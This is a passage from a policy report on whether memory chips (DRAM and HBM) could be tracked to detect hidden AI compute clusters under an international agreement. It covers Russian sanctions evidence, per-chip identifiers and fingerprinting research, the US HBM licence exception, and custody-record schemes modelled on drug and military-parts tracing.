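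Risinger and Hilgenstock compare what Russia pays with what China's other customers pay, instead of with what Russia paid in the past. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times as much as other customers did for the listed goods, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently.

The extra cost for memory was probably well below 300%. Russia's premiums on Chinese goods were lowest in Tiers 1 and 2. The method may also exaggerate these premiums, because one customs code can cover both cheap and expensive chips, and a country that buys the expensive ones will appear to be overpaying. The researchers acknowledge that Russia already paid more than others in 2021, possibly because its industry wanted higher-quality goods, and they do not claim that the controls caused the increase.

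### Russia's own ban on Korean memory

The clearest evidence about memory comes from Russia's own import rules. In spring 2022, soon after the invasion, Russia legalised what it calls parallel imports, which let traders bring in genuine goods of listed brands without the brand owner's permission. This made a grey market lawful on the Russian side. In May 2026 the industry ministry removed about 20 brands, including Samsung and SK hynix, from the list to protect domestic producers.

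By October the government was considering a reversal. CNews' *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026), citing the Russian edition of Forbes, says the order had caused a shortage of memory and other equipment, which hit data centres hardest. ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026) adds that data-centre operators' costs had risen. Lenta.ru's *В России задумали отменить ограничения на ввоз иностранной электроники* (2026) says a government working group on data centres for AI was discussing how to ease imports, and that buyers had struggled to get memory from the two Korean companies. These accounts rest on Forbes's unnamed sources, and the plan was still under discussion in late October.

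If the reports are right, Korean memory kept reaching Russian data centres for four years after the controls began, in large enough quantities that operators struggled without it. Nobody has published the amount. The worldwide shortage must also have made memory scarce and expensive in Russia in 2026, so the order may not be the only cause of the operators' difficulties.

A Russian ministry seems to have caused, within five months, the kind of shortage the coalition had wanted. It had an advantage over the coalition because Russian customs officers see the goods when they arrive. A lawyer quoted by Lenta.ru says importers now need the brand owner's consent, and that officers can confiscate shipments that lack it. The officers only have to recognise a Samsung product and ask for a letter showing consent, without needing to know which traders in Hong Kong or Turkey handled it.

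An international agreement could copy this by asking each member's customs service to check memory at the border. That might work against a private company, or traders moving memory through a country that wants to cooperate. It would not stop a government from building a hidden cluster, because the customs officers would work for that government. Russia began to reconsider once the rule hurt its data centres.

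Readmitting the brands may not bring much more memory into Russia. In *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products*, Chen (2026) expects US controls and tight world supply to make it difficult for either company to resume direct shipments or sell much more there. Buyers would still depend on traders and pay shortage prices.

### A steady flow or a single purchase

Supporters of the export controls on Russia can reasonably say they worked, because Russia got fewer of the listed goods and paid more for them at a time when it needed more. Critics are also right that Ukrainian investigators still regularly find controlled Western parts in Russian weapons. A missile factory needs new chips every month for years, so each lost supplier slows production, even if other suppliers eventually replace it.

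The operator of a hidden cluster needs a large amount of memory once, and then a modest supply of spares. Halving the average flow over four years would matter little to such a buyer if one large enough purchase got through. The extra cost would matter even less. If the memory normally cost $10 million, it would cost $15 million at a 50% premium and $40 million at China's 300% premium, while Scher and Thiergart expect a covert project to spend billions.

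A few sudden bursts in Russia's imports are a better guide to a single purchase than the averages. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, its Tier 1 imports from the Netherlands jumped from the usual $20 million or so to $63 million. Risinger and colleagues suspect that Russia was stockpiling. A government planning to break an AI agreement could do the same during the negotiations, when the purchase would still be legal.

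Another burst came after the controls were in place. In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of Tier 3.A goods from India. This tier includes electronic components other than memory chips. By June 2024 monthly purchases had reached $69 million. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banks with a veiled threat of sanctions. Purchases rose again to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. This was a quick success for a policy meant to stop a continuing flow, but a buyer who needed only one delivery would already have had it.

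Both bursts appear in monthly trade statistics because they were well above Russia's normal purchases from those countries. A hidden cluster in a country that imports little memory might produce a similar jump. But the statistics arrive late, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the draft treaty's limit in twelve days. The April 2026 tracker, for example, uses Chinese data only up to October 2025 because the later months looked incomplete.

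In a much larger case in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. No court has yet ruled on the charges. If they are true, a great deal of hardware got past the controls, even though servers are far easier to recognise than memory. Investigators eventually found the alleged scheme, but they had a US manufacturer's records to examine and a clear offence to pursue. They might have neither when someone buys ordinary DRAM from brokers in Shenzhen.

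Visits to the buyers might not have been conclusive. Risinger and colleagues mention that smugglers have used "dummy" data-centre servers to disguise American GPUs sent to China, and an officer who only counted machines could count the dummies as real servers.

Russia was an easier target than a hidden cluster would be, for two reasons. It makes no DRAM on a useful scale, whereas China has CXMT. The coalition was also trying to stop every listed chip from entering one country, so any shipment to Russia was suspicious. Under an AI agreement, ordinary DRAM would still go to every member, and inspectors would have to identify which of it was going to a hidden cluster.

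In another way, the chip trade with Russia was harder to police. A missile needs only a handful of chips, and a courier could carry enough for many missiles in a suitcase. The memory for a cluster takes up more space and costs more, and the seller has to find that much stock. These differences would help inspectors only if the purchase stood out from the rest of the trade, and a patient buyer could spread it over a year and dozens of sellers.

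The best proof that controlled chips reach Russia comes from its weapons. When a missile or drone comes down in Ukraine, investigators can take it apart and read the makers' names on the chips, without the buyer's cooperation or any record of the sale. Inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster before they could examine its memory in the same way.

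## Whether a single memory chip can be identified

The maker's name on a chip found in a missile does not show who bought it. To find the buyer, investigators would need both a record of the chip's sales and a way to tell it from thousands of others of the same type. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need the same two things. A ledger might show that Micron sold a chip to a distributor in Singapore, but that doesn't help an inspector who finds a chip in a secret data centre and can't tell whether it is the same one.

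### Markings and stored numbers

The top of a packaged DRAM chip usually shows the maker's name or logo and codes for the chip's type, date and batch. Anyone holding the chip can read these markings with a magnifying glass, and they stay on it when a recycler takes it off a module. At best, they identify a batch. Chip factories commonly process wafers in lots of 25. At 900 dies per wafer, a lot gives up to 22,500 chips with the same markings, enough for about 2,800 desktop modules. If a distributor splits the lot among five customers, the markings will not show which of them bought a particular chip.

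Printing is also easy to fake. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) describes how counterfeiters mark inferior chips as better ones, or take the die out of an old package and put it in a new one. They do this to get a higher price, but the same methods would work just as well to hide where a chip came from. Makers could print a different number on every package, but anyone able to remove a batch code could remove that too.

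A module's serial number is in its SPD data. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, includes this data on all its standard modules (JEDEC, 2022). For DDR3, JEDEC set aside nine bytes for a "unique module identifier". Oxide Computer Company's *spd ddr5* (2024), a file of definitions for software that reads DDR5 modules, lists a 128-byte region for manufacturing information.

The SPD fields about the DRAM itself are less specific. Samsung's *M471A5244CB0 CTD00* (2018), a table of the SPD contents of a laptop module, has one code for the DRAM's manufacturer and another for the chip's revision. Thousands of modules of the same type would share both codes.

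The module's serial number can't identify the chips once a recycler has removed them, and it may be false to begin with. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (Talukder, Menon and colleagues, 2019) cites a demonstration that counterfeiters can rewrite SPD data to make a module look genuine or better than it is.

Codes inside the chip are harder to change. In *dt-bindings*, a change to the Linux operating system for an older type of phone memory, Werner (2021) explains why these codes are useful to device makers. A company may buy memory for one product from several suppliers, so the chips can differ from one device to the next. The software therefore reads the maker and revision from the memory when the device starts. An inspector could use the same codes to spot a chip whose package carries the wrong company's name, but they identify only the type of chip, not the individual chip.

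LPDDR5 also has room for a serial number. The Linux kernel's *LPDDR5 SDRAM compliant to JEDEC JESD209-5* describes an eight-byte "serial ID" that a device can read from the chip. Eight bytes are enough to give every chip its own number, but the description does not require this. Its example is a 3, a 1 and six zeros, which looks more like a placeholder than a real serial number. Inspectors could find out what makers do in practice by reading the numbers from a few hundred phones and looking for repeats.

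HBM has the clearest identifier. The 2015 edition of JEDEC's HBM standard specifies a read-only register containing the maker, the place, year and week of manufacture, and a 34-bit serial number described as a "Unique ID per device", which allows about 17 billion values. An inspector would read the register through a slow test connection. According to Cadence, which sells chip-design tools, this connection has been part of HBM from the first generation to HBM3. The stack sits beside a processor, so the inspector would probably need the accelerator maker's help to reach the connection.

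| Identifier | Memory | Who can read it | What it identifies | If someone removes the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed marking | DDR5, LPDDR5, GDDR7 | Anyone holding the chip | A type and batch | Stays on the package, unless someone erases it |
| SPD serial number | DDR5 modules | Anyone able to run software on the computer | One module | Stays with the old board |
| Maker and revision codes | LPDDR5 | The device's own software | A type | Stay in the chip |
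| Serial ID | LPDDR5 | The device's own software | One chip, if the maker gives each a different number | Stays in the chip |
| Serial number | HBM | Someone with access to the test connection | One stack | Stays in the stack |

HBM has the best identifier of any DRAM, but it needs one least because tracking an accelerator also tracks its HBM. For ordinary DRAM, an inspectorate would have to ask the makers what identifying numbers their DDR5 and GDDR7 dies contain, including any that only factory test equipment can read.

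### Testing who made a chip

An inspector who distrusts the labels can test the chip itself. No two DRAM cells are identical, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences in their size and wiring. These differences normally don't matter, since makers specify timings with a safety margin. If a tester pushes the chip past its limits, the weakest cells fail first. The pattern of failures comes partly from the maker's design, which all chips of that type share, and is partly specific to the individual chip.

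Talukder, Menon and colleagues used the shared part to test who had made a module. To read DRAM, a computer opens a row of cells and waits for their small charges to register. The recommended wait for the modules they tested is 10 to 15 nanoseconds, and they cut it to 5. They filled each module with four simple patterns of ones and zeros, read them back too fast, counted the wrong bits and noted where the errors clustered. This gave 26 measurements for each row, which they call a page.

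Researchers tested 25 DDR3 modules from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which they sorted into seven classes by maker, part number and version. For each class, they trained a program on one module, then had it accept or reject memory pages from the other 24. In the four classes where the test worked, the program accepted 74–99% of pages on average from modules of the same class at room temperature, and fewer than 2% from the others. Changing the voltage by 1% or the temperature by 15°C made little difference.

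Under all four test conditions, every module of the right class in those four classes scored at least 57%, and no module of the wrong class scored above 29%. A cut-off of 40% would have sorted them all correctly.

Two other classes had only one module each, leaving nothing to test the program on. In the last class, the program trained on one Micron module accepted no pages from the other, supposedly identical module. The second module's circuit board had a different layout from the one given on its label, so the researchers concluded that it was either counterfeit or mislabelled. The program may therefore have been right to reject it, but they had no third module of the type to confirm this.

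A test like this could help with a case like Powev's, where the product listings do not name the company that made the dies. An inspector would need known samples from each candidate manufacturer and a version of the test for DDR5. But the inspector would learn little about how a chip reached its owner. The researchers put modules labelled as made in China and Singapore in the same class, and acknowledge that the method can't detect extra chips from the genuine factory. If CXMT made an undeclared batch for a hidden cluster, the test would not distinguish those chips from CXMT's other memory.

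### Testing whether a chip is used

There is less evidence on detecting used DRAM. Talukder and colleagues mention that a recycled DRAM chip was about 8% more vulnerable to Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly opening one row of memory cells disturbs neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. They don't say how many chips this figure is based on.

Even if the 8% figure is right, it would be hard to use on a chip whose condition when new is unknown. *FP-Rowhammer* (Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues, 2023) reports hammering 3,611 areas of 2 MB each on 36 DDR4 modules of the same type. Nearly all produced flips, ranging from 1 to 1,799 per area, with an average of 711. An 8% increase would add about 57 flips to the average area, far too few to stand out from that spread. An inspector could average over many areas, but new modules would probably differ from one another too.

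Most of the detailed work in the 2021 study by Talukder and colleagues concerns SRAM, a type of memory whose cells settle on a one or a zero when the power comes on. Ageing changes which way some cells settle. The researchers imitated years of use with heat and high voltage, and compared the aged chips with fresh ones. Across 345 chips from five makers, their method scored 93% for identifying the maker and 71% for the part number, on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. DRAM stores data differently, so these scores can't be assumed to apply to it.

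Physical inspection may be more practical. X-rays and electron microscopes can reveal some recycled chips, although Talukder and colleagues consider the equipment too expensive for routine checks on cheap parts. Cost would matter less to an inspectorate examining a few hundred suspect chips. If the chips were second-hand, inspectors would know to start with refurbishers, but not with which one.

### Matching one particular chip

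To find out who bought a chip, inspectors need the part of its error pattern that no other chip shares. They also need an earlier measurement of the same chip, called enrolment, to compare it with. *FPHammer* (2022) describes a system that recognises computers by their memory. If a fingerprint matches nothing in the database, the system registers a new device, so it cannot identify a computer whose memory it has not measured before.

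The doctoral thesis *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) has some of the best evidence that such fingerprints are unique. Its method fills 8 KB of a chip with ones and reads them back a hundred times, waiting 9.8 nanoseconds instead of 18. The fingerprint is the list of cells that failed in at least a tenth of the readings, and it takes about 88 milliseconds to produce.

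The similarity score for two fingerprints is the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 500 cells have 400 in common, they contain 600 different cells and the score is 0.67. In tests at 70°C on 223 LPDDR4 chips from three makers, repeated fingerprints of the same area scored at least 0.65, and fingerprints of different areas scored below 0.25.

Match scores fell as the temperature difference between two readings grew, and one maker's chips were especially sensitive. A difference of 5°C had little effect, so a factory could work around the problem by recording each chip at several temperatures.

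Age is a bigger uncertainty. In the thesis, 45 chips changed little over 30 days in most of the areas measured. A chip from a retired server would have aged for years, and the thesis acknowledges that longer ageing may have stronger effects.

Tehranipoor (2018), in *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, fingerprinted three older DRAM chips by the values their cells take when the power comes on, and followed them for about 18 months, using heat to speed up their ageing. The share of stable bits fell from 89.7% to 81.9% in one chip, from 91.6% to 84.6% in another, and by just over a percentage point in the third, so most of each fingerprint survived. But the method did not work on a newer DDR2 chip, whose start-up values mostly followed its internal layout. The result is therefore weak evidence about DDR5.

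Venugopalan and colleagues used Rowhammer to fingerprint 98 DDR4 modules from two makers. Rowhammer doesn't flip the same cells every time, so they hammered each area repeatedly and compared how often each cell flipped. They report 99.91% accuracy, but that overstates how well the method works, because most comparisons were between different modules. If 36 modules are each compared with 36 stored fingerprints, only 36 of the 1,296 comparisons are true matches, so a test that never found a match would still be 97% accurate. The share of true matches found is a better measure, and it was 97.06%, with no false matches.

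This result depended on leaving the modules in place. When the researchers removed six modules from their computers and put them back, the test found only 50% of the true matches, even though just minutes had passed. Rebooting alone did not reduce the number of matches found. The researchers suspect that slight changes in how a module sits in its socket alter its electrical behaviour, and conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole system, not just the memory. They did not test the effect of temperature.

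This is a serious problem for custody, because chips that move are the hardest to follow. A factory would measure a chip in its own tester. Years later, an inspector might measure it in different equipment, after a recycler had reballed it for use on another board. Neither the thesis nor Venugopalan and colleagues tested anything like this. The thesis's method may work better under these conditions, but someone would have to show that before an agreement relied on it.

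Newer DDR5 chips also complicate identification because they correct isolated errors internally before sending out data, which hides some of the weak cells. The thesis predicts that reading these chips even faster would produce enough errors for a fingerprint, but it does not report testing this.

### Recording every chip at the factory

Suppose fingerprints did survive the journey, and that the memory makers produce 20 billion chips a year, a round number assumed here to show the scale. To allow for temperature, a factory might take each chip's fingerprint at ten temperatures, five degrees apart. It might also measure two areas of the chip, in case one of them changed with age. That makes 20 readings:

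20 readings × 0.088 seconds = 1.76 seconds per chip

20 billion chips × 1.76 seconds ≈ 35 billion seconds, or about 1,100 years

So the industry would have to be testing about 1,100 chips at all times. This looks feasible, because makers already test their chips hot and cold on machines that handle hundreds at once. Waiting for the chips to reach ten different temperatures would probably take much longer than the readings.

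The amount of data would also be manageable. The method in the thesis searches for areas with at least 512 weak cells. Recording each cell's position takes two bytes, so a fingerprint of 512 cells needs about 1 KB. Twenty fingerprints for each of 20 billion chips a year would come to about 400 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives.

With so many entries, a search could still return the wrong chip even if false matches are very rare. The thesis compared about 40,000 areas of memory at 70°C, which gives some 820 million pairs, and none came close to a false match. A false-match rate of one in a billion would be consistent with that result, but would still produce about 20 wrong candidates in a search of one year's chips. Checking the second area should rule out nearly all of them, and so would the date code if it was genuine.

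The factory would find it harder to keep track of which chip was which. After testing, machines sort the chips by speed and put them on reels or trays. The factory would have to follow every chip through this process to know which 2,000 were on a reel before selling it to a distributor. For memory sold as wafers, the maker would have to enrol the dies before shipping them, or trust the customer to do it after packaging. Talukder and colleagues warn in their SRAM study that registering every chip adds cost and delays sales.

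A permanent number inside each chip would be simpler. The makers could set it with tiny fuses, which DRAM already uses to replace faulty cells with spares. At eight bytes each, the numbers for 20 billion chips would take up 160 gigabytes, about as much as a phone can store. The number would not change with temperature or when the chip was moved to a new board, and an inspector could read it instantly. Talukder and colleagues object that the extra circuitry would be too costly for SRAM chips, but the added cost should matter less in a DRAM chip with billions of cells. If LPDDR5 makers already put a different number in each chip, they would only have to start recording which customer received each one.

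A stored number is easier to copy than a fingerprint, though. A state with its own memory factory could give secret chips the numbers of legitimate ones, and a server's software could report any numbers its owner chose. Inspectors would need to read the numbers with their own equipment, and might use fingerprints to check a few suspicious chips.

Both systems depend on the factory enrolling everything it makes. A memory maker's host government could order it to leave out chips meant for a hidden cluster. Their absence from the database could become evidence, because a chip made after enrolment began should have an entry. But for years most chips without entries would just be old, and anyone hiding new ones could print an earlier date on them.

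### What one chip could tell an inspector

To identify a memory chip by its number or fingerprint, an inspector needs either the chip itself or control of the computer it is in. The operator of a hidden cluster would allow neither, so even a complete database of chips could not show where the cluster is.

But individual chips do leave such places. Customs officers might seize a shipment on its way in, or an employee might take a module out. A large cluster would also produce a steady supply of failed modules, which someone has to repair, resell or throw away. A module often fails because of one bad chip, so the other seven chips on an eight-chip desktop module might still be readable.

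An inspector could identify who made those seven chips and roughly when without enrolment, but would need enrolment to trace each one to its last recorded holder. If all seven had gone to the same distributor in one month, and its books showed a single customer buying 40,000 chips from that delivery, the inspector would have a company to visit. If the operator had bought from many brokers, the seven chips might trace back to seven holders, and inspectors would need a larger sample to see whether one buyer kept appearing.

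The inspector could also use the database at declared sites. If a data centre had registered its memory purchases, a sample of its modules should match those records, and any chips listed as sold to an unrelated company would need an explanation. In both cases, the database can trace a chip only as far as its last recorded sale. For a chip bought over a counter in Shenzhen, it might identify the company that supplied the trader, but the inspector would have to ask the trader who bought the chip.

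## Custody records, from the US rule on HBM to ordinary DRAM

A custody rule would require distributors, factories and traders to record who bought memory from them, so an inspector would have less need to question the Shenzhen trader. The United States has a rule of this kind for HBM. It applies to very little trade, but officials wrote it specifically for memory and published their reasons for its conditions.

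### What the HBM rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created License Exception HBM in December 2024, in the same rule that restricted HBM exports to China. A licence exception lets a company export restricted goods without applying for a licence if it meets fixed conditions. The rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December, and companies had to comply with the HBM controls by the end of that month.

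The exception still seems to be in force as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first wrote it. BIS's *Part 740*, a December 2025 copy of the regulations, shows no amendment to it. BIS changed other parts of the same regulations in November 2026, but the summary of the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no change to the HBM exception.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers only older HBM, because it limits bandwidth to 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre of memory. An HBM3 stack provides 819 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre, which is more than twice the limit.

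Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor that uses older HBM and orders the stacks from SK hynix. The company must buy them itself, and SK hynix must ship them straight to the packaging site, the plant that will mount them beside the processors. Distributors may not take part, and a freight company may handle the goods only if the packaging site hired it. BIS explains in the Federal Register (2024) that shipments through distributors carry a greater risk of diversion, and that a direct purchase ensures the exporter knows who designed the finished chip. Direct shipping also removes stops where someone could take stacks out of the shipment.

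The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. A site whose owner is based in the United States, Taiwan or another listed country must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the finished chips to their designer. If it sent the chips to anyone else, it would have to lie in a document that BIS can demand to see. The rule doesn't require anyone else to count the HBM stacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts other packaging sites less. A Chinese-owned plant in Malaysia, for example, would have to send the finished chips back to SK hynix, which would count the HBM units in them before passing them on to the buyer. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a notice to exporters, explains that this lets the exporter confirm that nobody has diverted the memory. The exception also rules out packaging at any plant in China that makes advanced chips, where HBM and powerful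 processors would be in the same place. Wherever the packaging happens, the finished chip must normally stay below BIS's performance limits for AI processors. Otherwise a company could use the exception to build the accelerators BIS is trying to restrict.

If the finished chips come back with 9,880 stacks instead of 10,000, the gap is 1.2%. Any gap above 1% is a "Red Flag", and SK hynix would have to resolve it before releasing the finished chips or sending more HBM to that designer or plant. If it could not, it would have to report the gap to BIS within 60 days of finding it, giving the quantities, the companies involved and the steps it was taking. The halt in deliveries is probably the stronger part of this condition, because the designer and the plant both lose business until someone explains the gap.

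The exporter is supposed to confirm that the numbers match, but a gap of 90 stacks would not raise a red flag. Some tolerance is reasonable because packaging ruins some stacks, but the rule does not require the plant to return the ruined ones. It also sets no period for adding up the losses, so a plant could lose 0.9% of every consignment indefinitely without raising a red flag.

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported in November 2026 that HBM had still reached unapproved buyers inside packages declared as processors, although the amount is unclear. Counting the memory that goes into a product does not control what happens to the product, and under the exception, the exporter's duty to count ends when the finished chips leave for their designer.

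BIS does follow some goods for longer. Under another exception from December 2024, suppliers of equipment to certain restricted chip factories must notify BIS 45 days before shipping it and report within 30 days of its installation. They must then confirm every year, for at least five years after they last service the equipment, that the factory is not using it to make advanced chips. Chipmaking machines are large, stay in one place and need regular visits from the supplier's engineers. Memory needs no servicing, so its seller has no ordinary reason to see it again.

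### Applying the conditions to ordinary DRAM

BIS expected ten notifications a year under its HBM exception. Ordinary DRAM has far more buyers, and most of the exception's conditions would work for it only in a weaker form.

Large cloud companies and phone makers already buy directly from memory makers, so a direct-purchase rule would change little for them. It would cut off small factories, which the memory makers leave to distributors. An agreement could instead license distributors and require them to report each customer and quantity, as many already do to their suppliers. Brokers would need licences too, or buyers could avoid being reported by buying from a broker.

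Direct shipping is useful for HBM because the memory is permanently attached to the processor at the packaging site. With DDR5, Samsung could ship every reel straight to the module factory and still learn nothing about later sales.

Sending finished modules back to the memory makers for counting would be impractical, because millions are sold each quarter. It would also require module makers to hand their products to competitors, since the memory makers sell modules too. Inspectors would have to count at the factory instead.

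They would also need a different threshold. A module factory that scraps one chip in a hundred would reach a 1% limit through scrap alone. If inspectors excluded reported scrap, a dishonest factory could report missing chips as scrap. The DRAM trade is also so large that 1% of it is a great deal of memory.

The performance limit has no equivalent for ordinary DRAM. BIS can say which processors with HBM are too powerful because their speed is measurable, but a 64 GB server module is the same product whether it is used in a hospital or a hidden cluster.

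The written confirmation would be the easiest condition to keep. Buyers above a certain size could declare what they did with their memory, and lying in the declaration could be an offence. Governments could also give DRAM its own code in export declarations, as BIS did for shipments under the HBM exception. The new code would separate DRAM from the flash chips that share its customs code, and would also cover DRAM modules, which have a different one.

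Ordinary DRAM is a low-sensitivity product under US law, but BIS has already set custody requirements for such goods in at least one case. Companies that use its exception for medical devices going to Russia must have a distribution system that keeps the devices from banned recipients. They can check the system through written assurances or spot checks by staff, auditors or humanitarian organisations, and must keep the results for five years. The number of spare parts sent to Russia or stored there may not exceed the number of matching parts in working devices.

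A limit on spares could be useful for memory. If a declared data centre had 16,000 modules installed and ordered 40,000 replacements, an inspector could see that something was wrong without identifying any chips. But the medical exception covers exports to a heavily sanctioned country, where every supplier expects scrutiny. An AI agreement would require similar paperwork for sales between companies that nobody suspects.

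### Serial records and quantity balances

The most complete custody record would list every chip by number and each of its sales. Each chip would have to contain a number that can still be read after the chip is removed from a board. HBM has such a number, but ordinary DRAM may not. If makers produce 20 billion chips a year and companies sell each one four times, the record would grow by 80 billion entries a year.

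Sellers could avoid most of that work by recording reels instead of individual chips. The maker would register which 2,000 chips were on a reel, and later sellers would report only the reel's number, reducing the total to 40 million entries. This works while the reel is sealed. Once a trader opens it and sells 300 chips to one customer and 500 to another, someone has to read the number on each chip, or the record will no longer show which customer has which chips.

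The alternative to tracking individual chips is to balance the quantities at each licensed firm, as an inspector might at a module factory. US law already has a simple version of this in License Exception ACM, which covers the manufacture and storage of advanced chips, including HBM, outside China. Companies using it must be able to account for the number of controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and must update the records at least every six months. BIS kept this exception in November 2026 when it scrapped most of the rule that had created it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

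An inspectorate that receives balances from many firms can compare them. If a distributor reports selling a million chips to a module maker and the module maker reports buying 900,000, one of them is wrong about 100,000 chips. The inspectorate can find this discrepancy without visiting either firm, and the chips don't need serial numbers.

Some quantity rules can be applied with even less information. US licence conditions for certain AI chips, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. An exporter can calculate this cap from its own sales ledger. Such a cap limits how much a country receives but provides no information about who uses the product there.

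Serial records help most when an inspector already has a chip and wants to know where it came from. To find a hidden cluster, inspectors usually have to trace memory from a sale to an unknown destination, so they mainly need to know which firms bought more than they can account for. Quantity balances are therefore probably the better first step, and they are also quicker to introduce because they don't require changes to the chips.

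But a factory can defeat a balance by selling chips secretly and replacing them with others bought for cash. Numbering the chips would make this much riskier. Suppose that 200,000 of the 2.3 million chips in stock at the factory in the earlier example, or 8.7%, are replacements. If inspectors checked the numbers on 50 randomly chosen chips against the factory's recorded purchases, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one replacement. The factory could avoid this by building the replacements into modules and selling them before the visit, so the timing of the visit would matter. Checking a sample of 50 chips would still cost far less than keeping a record of 20 billion.

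### Tracing medicines and military parts

Two US laws have already forced large industries to trace their products. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 covers prescription medicines. A December 2011 law required the Defense Department to write rules against counterfeit electronic parts.

| System | What companies track | Where tracking stops | Time from law to rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
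| Prescription medicines | Each package, by serial number | The pharmacy | 13 years, for the smallest pharmacies |
| Military electronics | Each part's origin, back to its maker where possible | The government's acceptance of the equipment | Nearly 5 years |

Each package of medicine has a code containing a product number, a serial number, a batch number and an expiry date. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies pass these details on electronically with each sale. There is no central database. Each company keeps its own records for six years and must answer requests from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within about two working days.

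Companies started exchanging batch-level records in 2015, and the FDA began enforcing the rule on serial numbers in 2018. Electronic tracing of every package was due in November 2023. Too many companies were not ready, so the FDA postponed enforcement and then staggered the deadlines, giving small pharmacies until November 2026.

Serial numbers on drug packages have been useful. When fake packages of the diabetes drug Ozempic turned up in the legitimate US supply in December 2023, the FDA could publish the batch and serial number for pharmacies to look for. The earlier, batch-level records were easy to forge. In January 2022 the drug company Gilead alleged that distributors had sold 85,247 bottles of counterfeit HIV medicine over two years, with false papers tracing bottles back to Gilead. Full electronic tracing should make that kind of forgery harder. It is hard to tell how many fakes it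 has kept out, because nobody knows how many there were before.

The defence rules followed a Senate investigation that found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Since August 2016, contractors have had to buy available parts from the original maker, its authorised suppliers or companies that buy only from them. Some military equipment needs chips that went out of production decades ago, so the rules let contractors use parts they cannot trace to the maker, but they must inspect and test these parts and are responsible for any that turn out to be fake.

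There is little evidence on results here either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 526 reports of suspect parts in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Contractors filed most of them, and the auditors found that the Defense Department's own agencies did not report consistently. The number of reports could therefore change because reporting changed, even if the number of fakes did not.

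These systems show that an industry can trace billions of cheap items, given enough time. They offer less hope of finding a hidden cluster, because they protect an honest buyer at the end of the chain. A pharmacist wants to know if a package is fake, and a contractor has to pay for a bad part, so both have good reason to check the seller's records. The operator of a hidden cluster already knows the memory is genuine and wants nobody to know who bought it. Under an AI agreement, sellers would have to provide truthful records about buyers who are trying to deceive them.

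Another advantage with medicines is that a pharmacy needs a licence, so a wholesaler can check whether its customer is allowed to buy. Anyone may buy memory, so even a company formed last week can order a pallet of it.

### Objections to a custody rule

The cost of recording sales depends mainly on whether people have to handle chips one at a time. If recording a sale cost one cent per chip, four sales would add four cents, more than 4% of the price of a 1 GB DDR4 chip in August 2023. For 20 billion chips, the industry would pay $800 million a year. If sellers instead recorded sealed reels at a dollar each, the total would fall to $40 million, or a fifth of a cent per chip. These costs are guesses, but they suggest that large companies could afford a serial record. The cost would be a much heavier burden for small traders who sell loose chips, who are also the most likely to stop keeping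 records.

Companies would worry about revealing commercial secrets and breaking antitrust law, but they could report to the inspectorate alone, or keep their own records and produce them on request, as drug companies do. Governments would be harder to satisfy. A list of everyone who bought server memory in China would help American intelligence locate Chinese data centres, including military ones, and a list of American buyers would help Chinese intelligence in the same way. Exempting military purchases to protect these sites would give governments an obvious way to hide a cluster.

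False declarations are a more basic difficulty, since a custody record is only as accurate as what people enter in it. Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53000 banned American chips to China* describes a South Korean company that bought US-made chips legally between 2020 and 2023 and imported them legally. Any record of those purchases would have been accurate, but the company then flew some of the chips to China on 144 trips without declaring them to customs. The case involved 53,000 chips worth $11.6 million.

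A quantity balance might have caught this company sooner, because the company would have had to show either the missing chips or the customers who bought them. It could have invented a Korean customer, but if the rule made both sides report, it would also have needed a front company to file the matching purchase, with an address that an inspector could visit. The extra work, and the evidence it leaves, may be enough to deter a private smuggler, but a government could set up the front company, supply its papers and tell its own inspectors to approve them.

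If a government refuses to join, members could treat every sale to its country as a sale to an unknown user and cap the total, much as the January 2026 licence conditions capped AI chips. That would limit a country that imports its memory, but it would do little about China, where CXMT makes DRAM. If China stayed out, CXMT's domestic sales would not appear in any custody record that outsiders could read. If China joined and then cheated, inspectors would need access to CXMT's factories to measure production themselves.

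The memory industry may also resist. *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SEMI, a semiconductor trade group, wrote to senior US officials during the shortage to warn that attempts to steer prices or production would make it worse. SEMI also asked the government to let companies keep signing long-term supply deals.

A custody rule would not set prices or production levels, so SEMI's argument does not apply to it directly. Companies could still fear that it would lead to such controls. A government that knew who was holding memory during a shortage might try to redirect it, so the agreement would have to restrict how governments could use the records. The industry could not easily call the rule's questions unreasonable, because the three largest memory makers asked their own customers similar questions in 2026.

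### Recording only bulk sales

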